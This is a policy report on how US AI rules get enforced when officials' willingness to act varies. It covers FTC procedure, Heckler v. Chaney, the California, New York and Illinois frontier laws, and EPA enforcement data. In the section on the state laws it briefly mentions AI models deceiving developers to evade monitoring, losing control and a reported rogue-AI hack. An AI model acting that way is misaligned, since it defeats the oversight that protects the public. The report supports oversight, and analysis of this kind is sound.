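# Designing AI oversight that survives swings in political enforcement appetite

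## Who enforces AI rules in the United States

The United States has no single regulator for artificial intelligence. Federal agencies, state attorneys general, private plaintiffs and foreign regulators can act against an AI company, often under general laws that long predate today's models. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have added laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

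Nearly all of these laws allow the enforcer to do nothing. A company that breaks a law against misleading the public about its safety testing will lose little if the official who could sue prefers not to. Officials' willingness to sue changes with elections, appointments and political pressure. The rest of this report is about which arrangements keep enforcement going when the people in charge would rather not enforce.

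### The steps of a case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, is the obvious federal enforcer if a developer advertises a chatbot as having passed safety tests that nobody ran. Section 5 of the FTC Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC (2025) defines a practice as deceptive if it involves a material representation or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The false advertisement is a deception case. If a chatbot exposed its users' medical records without breaking any promise, the FTC would have to show unfairness, which leaves more room for argument because someone must weigh the injury against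 the product's benefits.

When a customer or rival complains about a company, FTC staff decide whether to investigate, and they are not obliged to. Investigations before a formal charge are generally non-public, so outsiders may never learn that one existed or was closed. If staff go ahead, they can send a civil investigative demand, which is an order to hand over documents, give testimony or answer questions in writing. The company may ask the full Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses to comply, the Commission has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and it may decide that this is not worth the effort.

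FTC commissioners can issue a complaint only if they have "reason to believe" that a company has broken or is breaking the law, and even then they don't have to. A company that settles signs a consent agreement without admitting liability, and the Commission normally takes public comment for thirty days before deciding whether to make the order final. A company that contests the complaint gets a trial before an administrative law judge, and can then appeal to the Commission and after that to a federal court of appeals. The FTC can also skip its own tribunal and ask a federal court for an injunction.

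The FTC then monitors compliance with the order. An order usually binds the company sixty days after service, and each later breach exposes it to a civil penalty, which the FTC must again go to court to collect. A first breach of Section 5 typically brings an order to stop but no fine, because penalties apply mainly to breaches of an existing order or a specific FTC rule. So the developer in the example pays a penalty only if commissioners choose to act twice, perhaps years apart and with an election in between.

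The FTC says it monitors all its orders, but Rule 3.72(b) lets it reopen, modify or set aside a final order when the public interest or changed conditions warrant it, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Inside Privacy reported that in December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a seller of AI writing tools that the agency had charged in September 2024.

State cases go through much the same steps, as a current case in California shows. In August 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 15 November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing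 and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta could have stopped at any of these points, though announcing the investigation publicly probably made it harder to drop quietly. The next choice is whether to settle and on what terms, and an official who has lost interest can accept mild terms and still call the matter closed.

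### Enforcement discretion and *Heckler v. Chaney*

Enforcement discretion is an enforcer's freedom to decide which violations to pursue. Some of it is unavoidable, since no agency has the money to pursue every violation. But outsiders cannot tell whether an agency declined a case because it lacked money or because it wanted to favour the company, and federal courts will rarely examine the reason.

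The leading case, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), began when prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had approved the drugs for medical use but not for executions, and the prisoners wanted it to order warning labels, seize supplies and recommend prosecutions. The agency refused, saying that its jurisdiction was unclear and that it would decline to act even if it had jurisdiction. An appeals court called the refusal irrational and sent the case back with directions that the FDA carry out its statutory function. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, and no justice dissented from the result.

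The dispute was over how to read the Administrative Procedure Act, the federal statute under which people challenge agencies in court. It allows challenges to a failure to act, but not to decisions "committed to agency discretion by law". The Court had earlier treated that exception as very narrow, reserving it for statutes so broad that a judge would have "no law to apply", as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Judicial Review of Actions Legally Committed to an Agency's Discretion*. Courts therefore presume that they can review most agency decisions, but *Heckler* reversed that presumption for refusals to enforce.

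Justice Rehnquist's opinion gave several reasons. An agency deciding whether to enforce must weigh the strength of the case, its priorities and its budget, which it understands better than a judge does. Refusing to act generally coerces nobody, so it does not infringe on the liberty and property that courts usually protect. Enforcement actions also give courts something definite to review. Finally, a refusal resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which courts have long left to the executive branch. Rehnquist acknowledged that agencies might enforce too weakly, but left it to Congress to decide whether courts should police that.

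Congress can do so by writing the duty into the statute. The Court's example was a labour law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a union member's complaint about an election and, on finding probable cause, "shall" sue. A court could review the Secretary's refusal because the statute supplied a standard. The Court left open whether courts could review an agency's refusal to act when the agency refuses solely because it believes it lacks jurisdiction, or when it has "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it abdicates its duties. Justice Brennan, concurring, added other situations, including refusal to enforce a regulation still in force and non-enforcement in return for a bribe.

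These exceptions give less protection than they might seem to. Commissioners who announced that they would never bring an AI case might face a claim of abdication, but if they closed the same files one at a time, citing resources, there would be no policy to challenge. Justice Marshall, who agreed only with the result, objected to the presumption and would have let courts review refusals while giving the agency's reasons substantial deference. Courts could then at least have tested whether the stated reason was the real one. Under the majority's rule, a company can contest charges in court, but the people the law protects usually cannot get a court to review a decision not to bring them.

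### Who can act against an AI company

As of December 2026, the FTC has the broadest federal mandate because Section 5 of the FTC Act covers most businesses outside banking and common carriage, and the agency can apply it to AI without an AI-specific rule. Its commissioners no longer have removal protection, so the president can dismiss them without citing a cause such as neglect of duty.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that companies choose to hand over, but it does not regulate those companies. If one stopped cooperating, CAISI would have no violation to charge. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS, lists agreements for testing before release with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. It notes that participation under the June 2026 executive order on early government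 access to models is also voluntary. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, likewise describes CAISI as a voluntary testing ground.

Commerce's coercive power lies in export controls. On 12 June 2026 the department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) objects that officials improvised with powers that weren't designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process. Bullock favours much of the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft that would give CAISI $100 million a year and power to make rules for independent audits. Zweifel-Keegan puts the draft's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. But Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns,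 and that the department might not make the new regime a priority. Enforcement could therefore be weak even if Congress created a capable regulator.

State attorneys general, most of them elected, do not answer to the president and can sue under their own states' laws. Private plaintiffs can sue where a law gives them a claim and they have standing (roughly, a concrete injury of their own). Dowd, in *Heckler v. Chaney (1985)*, points out that an agency's refusal to act does not bar such suits. Foreign regulators can reach American companies that do business in their territory. The most important is the European Union. According to CSIS, its rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law. They set a lower threshold of computing power and let regulators designate smaller models that pose systemic risk.

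### The three state frontier laws

The three statutes share most of their text. Each applies to a "frontier developer", one that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The table draws on the text of the statutes, as given in AGORA's archive copy of the Californian law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. The California start date comes from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) and the general Illinois start date from Latham & Watkins (2026).

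| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Large developers publish | Safety framework; report with each new model | Safety framework; report with each new model | Safety framework; report with each new model; audit summary and redacted audit report |
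| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Who sues for the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

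In its safety framework, a company explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only in-house. A company that fails to follow its own framework violates the law. Large developers also send the state summaries of their assessments of in-house risk, every three months by default. All three laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

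A "critical safety incident" is narrower than the phrase suggests. It covers four events:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

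"Catastrophic" here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. An AI agent that broke into another company's servers, hurt nobody and did a few million dollars of damage would count only if it also met the deception test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 had not covered OpenAI's hack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this a mistake. All three statutes leave other legal duties and remedies in place, so an attorney general can still look for another law to use.

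Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act gives the new office power to write rules, which could in time demand more detail from companies. That might matter because even a determined attorney general can enforce only the duties that the law contains. Bullock observes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones framework in general terms, and sees no realistic way to make the company write a better one.

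Illinois followed in July 2026. Governor JB Pritzker said at the signing that many in Washington were captive to special interests that profit from the absence of regulation, the Daily Herald reported. The state's distinctive addition is an annual audit, in which an outside firm checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and transparency duties. The statute forbids any financial interest between auditor and developer, as well as fees tied to the findings. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, and Bullock expects competition for clients to favour the firms that cause the least trouble. Illinois gave its agency no explicit power to write rules that might prevent this.

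The state statutes set penalties per violation, so several breaches could add up, although Zweifel-Keegan describes the penalties as caps on total liability. Even so, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it, and the main penalty clauses do not apply to frontier developers with annual revenue below $500 million. In New York and Illinois, the administering agency can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day, after a hearing, on a company that fails to file an ownership and contact statement or files a false one. The safety duties themselves have no second enforcer. New York and Illinois expressly deny private persons the right to sue over violations, and California reserves the civil penalty to its attorney general. California does, however, let employees who work on safety risks sue over retaliation for whistleblowing and recover their lawyers'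 fees.

None of the three laws has a clause like the one in the labour statute that the Supreme Court contrasted with the FDA's. New York's attorney general "may" sue. In California and Illinois a violator "shall be subject to" a civil penalty, but in *Heckler* the Supreme Court rejected the argument that similar wording, under which offenders "shall be imprisoned" or fined, required anyone to prosecute them. *Heckler* interpreted federal law, so it does not bind state courts interpreting their own statutes, though they may well find its reasoning persuasive. The state laws do require each office that receives developers' incident reports to review them, and New York's office must also consider forwarding them to the attorney general. Whether a company pays a penalty for breaking its safety duties is up to one elected official in each state.

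## What enforcement appetite is and how it is measured

Enforcement appetite is how willing an enforcer's leaders are to use the powers and resources they have. Attorney General Bonta showed some when he sued OpenAI, since another official with the same staff and statutes could have let the matter drop.

Appetite is easily confused with three other things. Enforcement capacity is the staff, money, expertise and legal powers that an enforcer could use if it wished. The strictness of the law is how much it demands of companies and how heavily it lets an enforcer punish them. Compliance is how far companies obey the law. A change in appetite or any of these three can alter the number of cases and the size of penalties, so a single statistic rarely settles an argument about appetite.

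High appetite isn't always good. An eager enforcer may bring weak cases, and a reluctant one may be right that a warning would fix the problem. Officials can also be keen to pursue one kind of company and unwilling to pursue another.

AI enforcement is too new to show how to tell these things apart in practice, so most of the evidence below comes from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has decades of enforcement records that its critics check closely.

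### When penalties halve

Suppose an agency imposes half as much in penalties this year as last. Its leaders may have become more lenient, but there are other explanations, and each would leave different traces:

- If appetite fell, staff would still be finding violations at the old rate, but leaders would be settling similar ones for less or leaving them alone.
- If capacity fell, the agency would have lost investigators or lawyers first, and those who stayed would be closing about as many cases each as before.
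- If the law became milder, there would be a new statute, rule or court decision with a date on it, and penalties would drop only for the violations it covers.
- If compliance improved, inspectors visiting randomly chosen sites would find fewer violations.

It is also possible that none of the four changed and that last year's total included one enormous case. EPA's penalties fell 63 percent in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), from $1.77 billion to $652 million, according to its *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026). Hino Motors, which had falsified emissions data for truck engines, accounted for 69 percent of the 2025 total. EPA says the two years look similar without the largest penalty in each, so the fall is almost no evidence about appetite in either direction.

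The penalty series also seems to contain a mistake. EPA lists $454.65 million for both fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2019. It lists $89.61 million for fiscal 2017, but Bob Holden and Elise Henry, lawyers who advise companies, put that year's penalties at about $1.7 billion in a 2020 Bloomberg Law column, with most of the money coming from Volkswagen. A trend line based on EPA's table would be wrong for the first Trump years.

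Appetite is hardest to distinguish from capacity, because leaders with little appetite for enforcement can reduce an agency's capacity to do it. By the end of June 2026, EPA had lost more than a quarter of its workforce since Trump's return, according to Inside Climate News' *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows*. Congress had cut the agency's budget by about 4 percent instead of the 55 percent the president requested, so lawmakers' budget decisions don't explain most of that loss. Low appetite probably helped cause this fall in capacity. The distinction still matters because a new administrator can change the agency's priorities in a week but can't rehire thousands of people that fast.

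### Which measures respond first

New leaders issue instructions before the statistics change. On 12 March 2025, less than two months after the inauguration, EPA's acting enforcement chief told staff to get a political appointee's approval before any action that would "unduly burden or significantly disrupt" energy production. *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term* (2026), by the Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group critical of the administration, describes the memo. The same month, the Justice Department, which files EPA's lawsuits, dropped a case against Denka, a chemical company that had run a plant in Louisiana. Such steps barely show up in annual totals, but they are good evidence of appetite because they require no extra staff and no change in the law.

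The number of inspections can change within months, but it also depends heavily on capacity and circumstances. On-site inspections fell from 8,173 in fiscal 2019 to 3,201 in fiscal 2020, when the pandemic kept inspectors at home. The number also depends on what is counted as an inspection. EPA reported that its "compliance monitoring activities" rose by 11 percent in fiscal 2025, but the whole increase came from off-site checks, and on-site inspections fell slightly. In *Making America Polluted Again*, Sellers, Barrett and colleagues (2026) used EPA's public database to compare 21 January to 30 November in each year. They found fewer inspection activities in 2025 than in 2024 in every major programme, with a drop of under 5 percent for water pollution and more than a third for toxic substances.

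The next measure is cases opened, which is probably the best count of appetite that outsiders can get, though it lags somewhat. Just over two thirds of EPA's lawsuits reach the court with a settlement already attached, so lawyers did most of the work earlier, perhaps under a different president. But somebody in the current administration still has to agree to file, so a sharp drop in the first year suggests that leaders are holding back cases that were ready or nearly ready. New administrations don't have to start slowly. Sellers and colleagues found that filings since 2005 peaked at 223 in 2009, Barack Obama's first year.

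The number of cases concluded responds much later to a change in leadership, because most of those cases began under the previous administration. Stoll and Fredrickson (2026), in *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped*, calculated that 87 percent of the air pollution cases EPA closed in 2025 had begun before Trump took office. Total penalties are just as delayed and also depend on a few giant settlements, so they are the worst guide to a new leader's intentions.

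The share of cases that end with no penalty can be an early or late measure of enforcement appetite, depending on which cases are counted. Among administrative cases, which EPA handles itself without going to court, Sellers and colleagues found that the no-penalty share rose from 18 to 29 percent for cases that EPA both filed and settled within the year. For all concluded cases, many of them from the Biden years, it rose only from 62 to 65 percent. The two series cover different mixes of cases, so their levels aren't comparable, but the larger rise in the first is about what one would expect if new leaders had become more lenient.

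| Measure | Before | 2025 | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections, fiscal years | 8,611 (2024) | 8,296 | EPA |
| Off-site checks, fiscal years | 4,012 (2024) | 5,724 | EPA |
| Civil lawsuits filed, first year in office | 67 (Biden) | 16 (Trump) | Environmental Integrity Project |
| No-penalty share, administrative cases filed and settled in the year | 18% (2024) | 29% | Sellers and colleagues |
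| No-penalty share, all administrative cases concluded | 62% (2024) | 65% | Sellers and colleagues |
| Civil cases concluded, fiscal years | 1,851 (2024) | 2,127 | EPA |
| Civil penalties, fiscal years | $1.77 billion (2024) | $652 million | EPA |

### The argument over EPA's record in 2025

In March 2026 the EPA announced its strongest enforcement results in years. It reported concluding 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years, and over 2,300 in Trump's first year back, 400 more than in Biden's last (EPA, 2026). A month earlier, the Environmental Integrity Project had described a "dramatic collapse", with 76 percent fewer civil lawsuits than in Biden's first year. After the announcement, Cynthia Giles, who ran EPA enforcement under Obama, credited the Biden administration with 93 percent of the civil penalties and injunctive relief (the clean-up work and equipment that violators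 must pay for) in fiscal 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden* (2026).

The Hino case shows how all three can be right. Myskow and Sorg (2026) pointed out in *Trump’s EPA Claims Strong Enforcement, But Data Tells a Different Story* that the government announced the penalty on 15 January 2025, five days before the inauguration. A court sentenced the company in March. EPA counts the money in fiscal 2025, most of which fell under Trump, while Giles credits the people who built the case. The Environmental Integrity Project counts new lawsuits, so the money doesn't affect its total.

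Some of the confusion arises because 112 days of fiscal 2025 had passed before Trump took office. Counting from the inauguration doesn't resolve it, because a new president inherits open cases. Of the 40 lawsuits the government settled in Trump's first year back, 33 had begun under earlier administrations. Foley & Lardner's *EPA’s Revised National Enforcement and Compliance Initiatives*, a law firm's analysis with no evident stake in defending Biden's record, notes that many of the 2025 actions started before Trump returned to office and that the real direction of enforcement may become clear only in later years.

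EPA concluded 276 more cases than in fiscal 2024, and most of the increase came from orders that required violators to comply but imposed no fine, which rose by 264. Penalty orders rose by 23, and concluded lawsuits fell by 11 to 49, the lowest number in ten years. Over 300 of the concluded cases, more than the entire increase, were about whether water systems had filed inventories of their pipes, as a 2021 rule on lead in drinking water requires. Inside Climate News found that such cases made up more than a third of all administrative orders since Trump's return and cost the typical offender less than $600. Much of the record count therefore probably came from a newer legal duty that took few resources to enforce. Tim Whitehouse, who runs a watchdog group for public employees, told the outlet that EPA staff felt pressure to issue these orders to raise the numbers. If he is right, the count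 rose partly because officials knew people would look at it.

EPA's press secretary called the Environmental Integrity Project's findings "erroneous", according to NPR's *Trump's EPA issues record low legal actions against polluters, watchdog group finds*. But she cited the number of concluded cases, and the claim was about new lawsuits. The exact number of new lawsuits is uncertain. Sellers and colleagues give it as eight in their summary and 22 in the body of their report, over a slightly shorter period. The Environmental Integrity Project's figure of 16 is probably the most reliable, because it checked the database against court dockets. Even 22 would be a fall of 63 percent from 2024.

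Capacity explains part of this drop. At least a third of the lawyers in the Justice Department's environment division had left within a year, according to an E&E News analysis cited by NPR. But if the rest had kept filing at the old rate, lawsuits would have fallen by about a third rather than three quarters. Laura Thoms, a former lawyer in the division who now directs enforcement at the environmental group Earthjustice, says cases now need explicit approval from the division's political head. Together with the March memo, this is strong evidence that appetite for suing polluters fell in 2025.

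Enforcement appetite did not fall in every area. EPA charged 156 criminal defendants, up from 121 and the most since 2016, and it put much effort into stopping illegal imports of pesticides and engines. EDGI, the research network behind the Sellers report, says the agency has stopped publishing data on individual criminal cases, so outsiders can't easily check the criminal figures.

Jeffrey Hall, the current enforcement chief, argues that the aim is to get violations fixed quickly and that his critics care too much about penalties. Giles replies that refineries and chemical plants already know how to comply and need a motive from EPA. The 2025 figures can't resolve this disagreement about compliance. Even if Hall is right, his office chose not to use some of its strongest powers, which is what low appetite means here.

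The same lag will distort the figures for the next few years. Cases that EPA didn't open in 2025 can't close in 2027, so the number it concludes may fall even if its leaders become more willing to enforce the law. A future president who wants to sue polluters will probably look weak at first, because few of the cases they inherit will be ready to settle.

### A long decline under both parties

EPA's civil enforcement record looks more like a long decline than an enforcement cycle, a repeated rise and fall that follows changes in political control or leadership. Holden and Henry found that civil cases had been declining since 2008, under both Obama and Trump, and suggested that companies were reporting more of their own violations. Sellers and colleagues counted an average of about 90 lawsuits filed by the government each year in Trump's first term and about 62 a year under Biden, although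 many people assume that enforcement rises under Democrats and falls under Republicans.

Falling capacity accounts for much of the slide. The EPA's Office of Inspector General named the causes in the title of its 2021 report, *Resource Constraints, Leadership Decisions, and Workforce Culture Led to a Decline*. Between 2007 and 2018, enforcement funding fell by 18 percent after inflation and the number of actions with penalties fell by 48 percent, according to ENR's *EPA Watchdog Audits Cite Enforcement Falloff in Recent Years*. The agency lost 675 enforcement staff over the same period, according to Bloomberg Law's *Funding Cuts Caused EPA Enforcement to Plummet, Watchdog Says* (2021). The inspector general also blamed leaders' choices, including a shift towards major cases and, from 2017, greater deference to the states. Because the agency was losing money and staff, enforcement could have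 fallen even under an administration that wanted more of it.

Criminal cases fit the cycle thesis less well. Ozymy, Menard and Jarrell (2021), in *Persistence or Partisanship*, coded EPA's summaries of 2,588 prosecutions from 1983 to 2019. Outcomes were not always much more punitive under Democratic presidents or much reduced under Republican ones. The researchers think the president's party explains this pattern less well than budgets, the growing sophistication of the enforcement process and the agency's own commitment to deterring serious crime.

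*Persistence or Desistence*, a follow-up by two of them (Ozymy and Ozymy, 2023), has the clearest numbers. They counted 453 prosecutions in the first four fiscal years under Obama and 262 in the first four under Trump, or 113 a year against 66. That is a drop of 42 percent. (The paper says 58 percent, but that is 262 as a share of 453.) Prosecutions had already fallen from a peak of 136 in fiscal 2012 to 81 in fiscal 2016, and Trump's average was only about a fifth below the 2016 figure. They conclude that the agencies kept prosecuting serious crimes, with a reduced but steady output.

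The lag weakens that conclusion. Ozymy and Ozymy assign each case to the president in office at sentencing, and two of their examples from the Trump years have docket numbers from 2015 and 2016. Some of the persistence they found must therefore come from cases begun under Obama. The earlier study relies on the same kind of case summaries, so it probably has the same problem, and its data stop in 2019. Their narrower studies are mixed too. *All Dried Up* reports a sizable drop in water pollution prosecutions under Trump, whereas *The Politics of RCRA Criminal Enforcement* (2026) finds that penalties for hazardous waste crimes rose less under Democrats than expected.

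A weaker version of the cycle thesis still holds. Particular leaders can cut enforcement quickly, as in 2025, but a change of party doesn't reliably restore it. The next section covers studies that try to isolate the effect of elections.

EPA's persistence in criminal cases may also not carry over elsewhere, because its criminal investigators work from field offices and have long had a good deal of autonomy. AI enforcement, by contrast, depends on a few people at the top, such as the FTC's commissioners or a single attorney general, who must personally approve each case.

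### What this means for AI

No enforcer has brought enough AI cases to form a data series like EPA's. Suppose an agency brings an average of two a year and that they arrive independently. The chance of a year with no cases is e⁻², or about 14 percent, even if the agency's appetite hasn't changed. The chance of two such years in a row is only about 2 percent, but by then half a presidential term would be over. Penalties would be even harder to interpret, since one settlement with a frontier developer could exceed all other penalties in the decade, as Hino's exceeded all of EPA's others in its year.

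People who want to judge appetite for AI enforcement will have to track who opened each case, who closed it, on what terms, and whether the evidence or the law changed in between. When new leaders undo a finished case, as the FTC's did with Rytr, that is better evidence of appetite than a year's case total. Approval rules and staffing are also useful indicators because they change before case counts do. Bonta's lawsuit shows that he is willing to take on one very large company over one incident, but not whether his office would act on a less famous violation.

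The state frontier laws could provide a better measure because they require developers to report critical safety incidents. An observer could compare the number of reports with the number that led to questions, an investigation or a lawsuit, without having to guess how many violations there were to pursue. The comparison would be imperfect because companies may fail to report. State offices would also have to publish how many reports they received and what they did about each, with dates, because otherwise observers couldn't distinguish an official who ignored reports from one who received none.

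## How elections and changes of leadership move enforcement

The EPA filed far fewer lawsuits after the presidency changed in 2025, but the timing alone can't prove that elections affect enforcement, because a recession or court ruling in the same year could also have reduced filings. Researchers have tried to address this problem by comparing places that differ in their politics but in little else. Much of their work is about pollution and workplace safety, where agencies inspect thousands of similar sites.

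Political control is the influence that politicians exert on an agency through identifiable means: appointments, budgets, White House review, congressional hearings and instructions to staff. It doesn't include cases where staff respond to politics by guessing what politicians want, as when an investigator goes easy on a company because she thinks the White House would approve.

### How each lever reaches a case file

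Suppose an FTC lawyer is building a case against a developer that advertised safety tests nobody ran. The president chooses the commissioners who will vote on the complaint and designates the chair, who picks the head of consumer protection. These officials can let the case drop even if nobody above them has mentioned it.

Congress sets an enforcement agency's budget, which determines whether its lawyers can hire engineers to find out what a developer tested. Budget cuts slow the cases that politicians like along with the ones they don't. They also take time to have an effect, since an agency usually has money until the next appropriation.

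The White House can affect enforcement indirectly by reviewing rules. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reads major draft rules before agencies issue them, and an executive order of February 2025 extended this review to independent agencies such as the FTC. The office doesn't vet individual cases. But if it held up a rule on AI safety claims, a developer that made misleading claims would probably escape a fine, since Section 5 of the FTC Act alone rarely leads to one for a first violation.

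At a hearing, members of Congress can ask the FTC's chair why the agency has ignored the advertisement, or why it is harassing an American company. They can't order the chair to open or close a case, so hearings work mainly through embarrassment and the threat of a smaller budget. In February 2026 a senator asked Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about data suggesting that the SEC was enforcing less, and he demurred. Two months later the SEC published figures showing a steep drop in enforcement. The senator then questioned his candour in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

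Leaders can change enforcement most quickly by instructing staff. EPA's March 2025 memo required a political appointee's approval for some actions. Issuing it took no vote and no money, and a successor could withdraw it just as quickly.

Politicians can influence an agency's enforcement in several ways, as North Carolina's did. *Controlling the Regulators* (Bergquist 2019) recounts that the state's environment department lost two thirds of its staff between 2011 and 2014 because the legislature cut its budget. The governor raised the number of employees without civil service protection from 24 to 179. The department's director told staff to send polluters warning letters instead of formal notices of violation. In February 2014, the power company Duke Energy spilled 39,000 tons of coal ash into the Dan River. Some months earlier, the department had settled a case with Duke for a small fine,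 without making it remove ash from its leaking ponds.

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tried to find out which political lever matters most by tracking the output of seven federal agencies through the late 1970s and early 1980s and looking for shifts after political events. They found shifts at all seven, and new appointments had more effect than budgets, legislation or signals from Congress. But they compared each agency with its own past. A president who appoints a sceptic often cuts the agency's budget and changes its instructions in the same few months, so some of the effect attributed to the appointee may come from those other changes.

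### Close elections and the Clean Air Act

States that elect Republican governors differ from states that elect Democrats in many ways that could affect enforcement, such as how much heavy industry they have. But in a very close race, chance events such as bad weather on election day or a late gaffe can change who wins. Narrow Republican wins and narrow Democratic wins should therefore happen in similar states, and if enforcement diverges afterwards, the most likely cause is the winner's party. Researchers call this comparison a regression discontinuity design because they look for a sudden jump in enforcement at 50 percent of the vote.

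Bergquist used the method to study how state agencies enforced the Clean Air Act against large polluters from 2000 to 2017. After a narrow Republican win, agencies took 14 to 42 percent fewer enforcement actions than after a narrow Democratic one. In the median state, that is 6 to 18 fewer actions. The 42 percent estimate comes from fitting a line to the results on each side of the threshold, and the 14 percent estimate comes from a method for small samples that calculates how often a gap this large would appear if chance had picked the winners.

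Bergquist found that the governor's party had a clear effect only on warning letters and notices of violation, which an environmental agency can send cheaply and without lawyers. There was no clear effect on formal orders and lawsuits, but the study could easily have missed a large one, because the confidence interval runs from a fall of 59 percent to a rise of 32 percent.

Legislatures showed the opposite pattern. A narrow Republican majority made no detectable difference to the total number of actions, but formal actions fell by about 20 percent, or three in the median state. That drop is statistically significant at the 90 percent level but not at the usual 95 percent. It fits the theory that legislatures influence enforcement through budgets, because formal cases are expensive and often need the attorney general's office, whose budget the legislature also controls.

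The main estimate for governors rests on only 87 observations, and it counts races as close if the margin was below about nine points, though a race won by nearly nine points is hardly decided by chance. Bergquist reran the analysis of informal actions with tighter limits. In races decided by less than five points, the estimated effect was about as large, but only 45 observations remained and the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The data also come from states' own reports to EPA, so an agency that stopped reporting its letters would look the same as one that stopped sending them. Bergquist thinks this unlikely, since it might prompt EPA to step in.

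I still take the result seriously, because warning letters usually come before orders and lawsuits. The equivalent under the state frontier laws would be an office that receives a critical safety incident report and never asks questions about it.

### Battleground states and the Clean Water Act

Presidents of both parties have reason to avoid annoying voters in the states that decide elections. Gulen and Myers (2018), in *The Selective Enforcement of Government Regulation*, tested whether this affects how regulators treat facilities that discharge water into rivers and lakes. They ranked states by Democratic vote share in each presidential election and classed those near the middle, which together held about 150 of the 538 electoral votes, as battlegrounds. They then matched facilities in the same industry that were within 25 miles of each other across the borders between battleground states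 and others.

Gulen and Myers's sample included 11,398 facilities between 1976 and 2014. In an average year, regulators found violations at 10.9 percent of facilities on the battleground side and 22.8 percent of those on the other side. When a state became a battleground, its violation rate dropped towards that of neighbouring battleground states. The gap shrank to 5.9 percentage points when they compared each facility with itself over time. This is probably the better estimate because it removes permanent differences between facilities.

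EPA lets most states run the permit programme themselves, under its supervision, and nearly all of the effect came from those states. There was no significant difference where EPA ran the programme directly, though only a handful of states were in that group. Gulen and Myers infer that EPA supervises state regulators less strictly in battleground states. Politicians may have pressed for this, but cautious officials could also have relaxed supervision without being asked.

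Violation rates also depend on compliance and on how strict the rules are. Gulen and Myers argue that undecided voters are unlikely to make a state's factories cleaner, which seems right. Strictness is a bigger problem, because the published version of their paper, *The Selective Enforcement of Government Regulations* (2024), attributes part of the lower violation rate in battleground states to looser permit limits. A factory with a generous permit can discharge more without breaking it, so that part of the effect reflects milder rules rather than less appetite for enforcing them.

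The effect varied little with the president's party or the year of the presidential term. So electoral politics can shape what regulators do even when which party holds power makes little difference.

### How far enforcement follows party

Party seems to matter more in workplace safety. Makowsky (2012), in *Regulatory enforcement, politics, and institutional distance*, analyzed 1.6 million inspections from 1990 to 2010 by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts. Fines were smaller under Republican presidents, both when first issued and after companies had negotiated them down. But the presidency changed party only three times in those years, so the estimate may also reflect other differences between the Clinton and Bush years. State agencies also found fewer violations when local unemployment rose.

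More recent counts show a similar pattern. *Workplace Safety & Health Enforcement Falls to Lowest Levels in Decades*, by the worker advocacy group NELP, reports that OSHA's high-penalty cases fell from 131 in fiscal 2016 to 66 in fiscal 2018. OSHA carried out 34,625 inspections in fiscal 2024 and reports 30,273 for fiscal 2025, a fall of 13 percent.
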